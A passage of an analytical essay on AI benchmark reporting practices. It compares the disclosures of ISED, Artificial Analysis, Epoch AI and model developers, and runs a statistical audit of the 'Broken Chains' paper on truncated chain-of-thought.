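Canada's innovation department, ISED, goes further and proposes intervals for almost all evaluations. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. It then compares this model with one that scores 87 and concludes from the overlapping intervals that there might be no statistical reason to prefer either. The conclusion is right, but overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. If both models answered the same 100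 questions, a four-question lead could not be significant, because even a 4–0 split of the discordant items (those only one model got right) gives p = 0.125. Neither ISED nor the International Network asks for discordant counts, so an evaluator could follow both guides and still leave readers unable to run a paired test.

ISED also recommends keeping part of a test set private so that developers can't train on it. An evaluator who does this can still publish results by question number.

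### What testers and developers publish in late 2026

Two independent testers, the company Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI, publish more about their methods than most developers do alongside their scores. The table compares what they disclose with what Google disclosed in its results table for Gemini 4 Carbon.

| | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon table |
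|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | Effort level in the model's name | Effort level in some model names | Not shown |
| Token cap | 16,384 without reasoning; the model's maximum with it | Not in the general methods; given for some models | Not shown |
| Tokens spent | Totals for each model | In public logs for most of its tests | Not shown |
| Runs per question | 1 to 5 | Usually 8 or 16 on its smaller tests | Not shown |
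| Uncertainty | Not in the general test settings | One standard error either way | Not shown |

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* promises identical conditions for all models, but models without reasoning run at a temperature of 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends something else. The caps on output tokens also differ, so a gap between the two modes' scores may also reflect these settings. The difference in caps probably matters little, since few direct answers reach their limit of 16,384 tokens. Evaluations that run each task only once make up 45% of the company's main index, so nobody can measure how much those scores would change on a second run.

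Artificial Analysis's token reporting is better. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, it gives 54.3 million tokens for the whole index, and $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task. With the same figures for a lower effort level, a buyer could work out the price of each extra index point.

Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and plots each average with one standard error on either side. This range covers the true value only about 68% of the time, not the 95% that some readers may expect. Readers can open the logs of most of Epoch AI's own tests and see every reply, its token count and how it was scored. Epoch AI makes visitors pass a check that blocks automated programs, to keep the questions out of training data.

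Epoch AI's results also show why scores should be reported with their settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't identify them, because the people who run benchmarks often don't publish their prompts and temperatures. Epoch AI itself gives zero to any reply that doesn't state its answer in the required form, so Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on a test where guessing gets 25%. This rule could easily create a gap between modes if the model followed the format less often in one of them. Epoch AI also reports the reasoning limit for at least one model, which *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* gives as 16,000 tokens.

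Developers mostly publish a model's score at a high reasoning setting. Google DeepMind compares Gemini 4 Carbon with four other models but gives no effort level for any of them. It lists GPT-6 Astra at 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, which is the score Artificial Analysis reports for maximum effort, but readers would have to look that up. Google does give such details for other models in separate documents. For example, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite specifies single attempts, default sampling and high reasoning, with results on the smaller benchmarks averaged over several trials.

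Another Google document, the Google DeepMind model card *Gemma 4 31B*, compares the Gemma 4 models with "Gemma 3 27B (no think)". The label suggests that the Gemma 4 models did reason. If so, the improvement between generations includes whatever reasoning added.

Anthropic gives more detail about effort. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 reports results at maximum effort with default sampling, averaged over five trials, unless it states otherwise. On a hard coding benchmark, it also reports scores at several effort levels, from about 11.5% at low to 30.9% at maximum. Anthropic took its competitors' scores from their own cards, so those models may have run under different conditions. Maximum effort isn't always best. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did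 best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high".

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, a test of attacking known software flaws, compared with 30.3% for an earlier model, "while using substantially fewer output tokens". OpenAI is right to mention token use, but a buyer needs the token counts for both models. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI calls the model "comparable" to its predecessor on most categories of disallowed content, which it defines as not significantly different, but it needs an equivalence test to support that claim.

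Chlebus (2026) surveyed several model releases for *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluation*, a conference talk that also promoted an evaluation tool. Some releases included dozens of benchmark results, with 82 for one Qwen model, but Chlebus complains that developers rarely share the prompts, scoring rules and sampling settings behind them.

### An audit of *Broken Chains*

A result from February 2026 shows how much missing details can matter. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with no reasoning and only 17% with truncated reasoning, and concludes that incomplete reasoning can "actively mislead models".

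Su and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 under five instructions. The models had to reason only in code, only in written comments, in both, in ordinary chain-of-thought, or not at all. They first measured how many tokens each model used under each instruction with no token limit, then set caps at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that length. The 53% and 17% figures are for AIME problems under the 50% caps.

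The paper doesn't give the number of problems, but its rounded scores strongly suggest 30. One score is 97%, which requires at least 29 problems. The smallest total that fits all the AIME scores in the text is 30, which is also the number of AIME problems in a year. A total of 60 would fit too, but only if every count of right answers were even. With 30 problems, 53% is 16 right answers and 17% is 5. Their Wilson intervals are 36% to 70% and 7% to 34%.

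Su and colleagues report no intervals, tests or discordant counts, but the totals limit what the discordant counts can be. If direct answering solved all five problems that truncated reasoning solved, the discordant items split 11 to 0. If it solved none of them, they split 16 to 5. The next table gives the exact McNemar p-value at both extremes for this comparison and four others.

| AIME comparison | Cap, as share of usual length | Likely right answers out of 30 | Exact p |
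|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: no reasoning and chain-of-thought | 50% | 16 and 5 | 0.001 to 0.027 |
| DeepSeek: no reasoning and chain-of-thought | 30% | 14 and 2 | 0.0005 to 0.004 |
| Gemini: no reasoning and chain-of-thought | 10% | 20 and 5 | 0.00006 to 0.004 |
| Gemini: code only and comments only | 30% | 13 and 0 | 0.0002 |
| Grok: code only and code with comments | 30% | 27 and 24 | 0.25 to 0.51 |

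DeepSeek's gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is one of at least 16 such comparisons. The size of the gap is much less certain. Newcombe's interval for the 37-point difference runs from about 17 to 53 points if the two sets of right answers overlap as much as possible, and from 7 to 59 if they don't overlap at all. The difference in the last row, which is the paper's example of how mixing code and comments hurts, could easily be due to chance.

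The caps are a bigger problem than the statistics. Each cap was half the condition's usual output length, so one could be many times larger than the other. If DeepSeek normally wrote 8,000 tokens with chain-of-thought and 800 without, the caps would be 4,000 and 400. Direct answering would then have won with a tenth of the tokens allowed for chain-of-thought, which would make the result more impressive. But the paper gives no token counts, so readers can't tell which condition had the larger cap.

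The counts would also help explain a puzzling result in the no-reasoning condition, where models were told to give only the final answer. A bare AIME answer takes a few tokens, so a cap at a tenth of that length leaves no room for one. Yet Gemini apparently scored 67% at that cap. Perhaps the replies contained working despite the instruction, or the cap did not limit hidden reasoning. The latter is plausible for Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasoning users can't fully turn off. The cap may also never have taken effect for Grok, which scored 83% with chain-of-thought at a tenth of its usual length, though Su and colleagues treat that score as a sign of robustness.

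The paper tests models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, but it describes enforcing the five conditions through system prompts. It doesn't give the switch setting for each condition, so the comparison may be between two prompts rather than two modes.

The main obstacle to the claim that partial reasoning misleads models is uncertainty about how answers were extracted. Su and colleagues say only that they normalised each answer and compared it with the key by exact match. They don't mention forced answers in their methods, or how many truncated runs gave no answer. Suppose 25 of DeepSeek's 30 truncated runs failed. The partial traces might have misled the model if it gave wrong answers in all 25, but if it gave no answer in any of them, it ran out of tokens. Gemini scored 0% with comments only at both the 30% and 50% caps, which looks more like missing answers than partial reasoning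 misleading the model on all 30 problems.

Answer extraction also differed between conditions. For code, Su and colleagues took the answer from the program's output, so the program did the arithmetic that the model had to write out in the other conditions. Running the program uses no tokens, and this could explain much of code's advantage under a tight cap. Su and colleagues instead suggest that unfinished code keeps more of its meaning than unfinished prose.

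Forcing the model to answer from each truncated trace, and again with no trace, would test the claim directly. Carlon and colleagues ran a similar check on two other models and found higher accuracy with partial traces than with random tokens. Their questions were multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to the AIME, but it is evidence against the idea that unfinished reasoning generally misleads models.

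If Su and colleagues saved the outputs, they could resolve most of these doubts without rerunning anything. With 30 problems, one run of the whole capped experiment has only 2,400 replies, and a file with each reply's token count, stop reason and extracted answer would be enough. Until then, their result supports only the narrower claim that, under these prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved far fewer AIME problems when a cap cut into its usual chain-of-thought than when it was told to answer directly. Someone who has to work under a tight cap should test direct answers first, as Nie and colleagues' sweeps also suggest.
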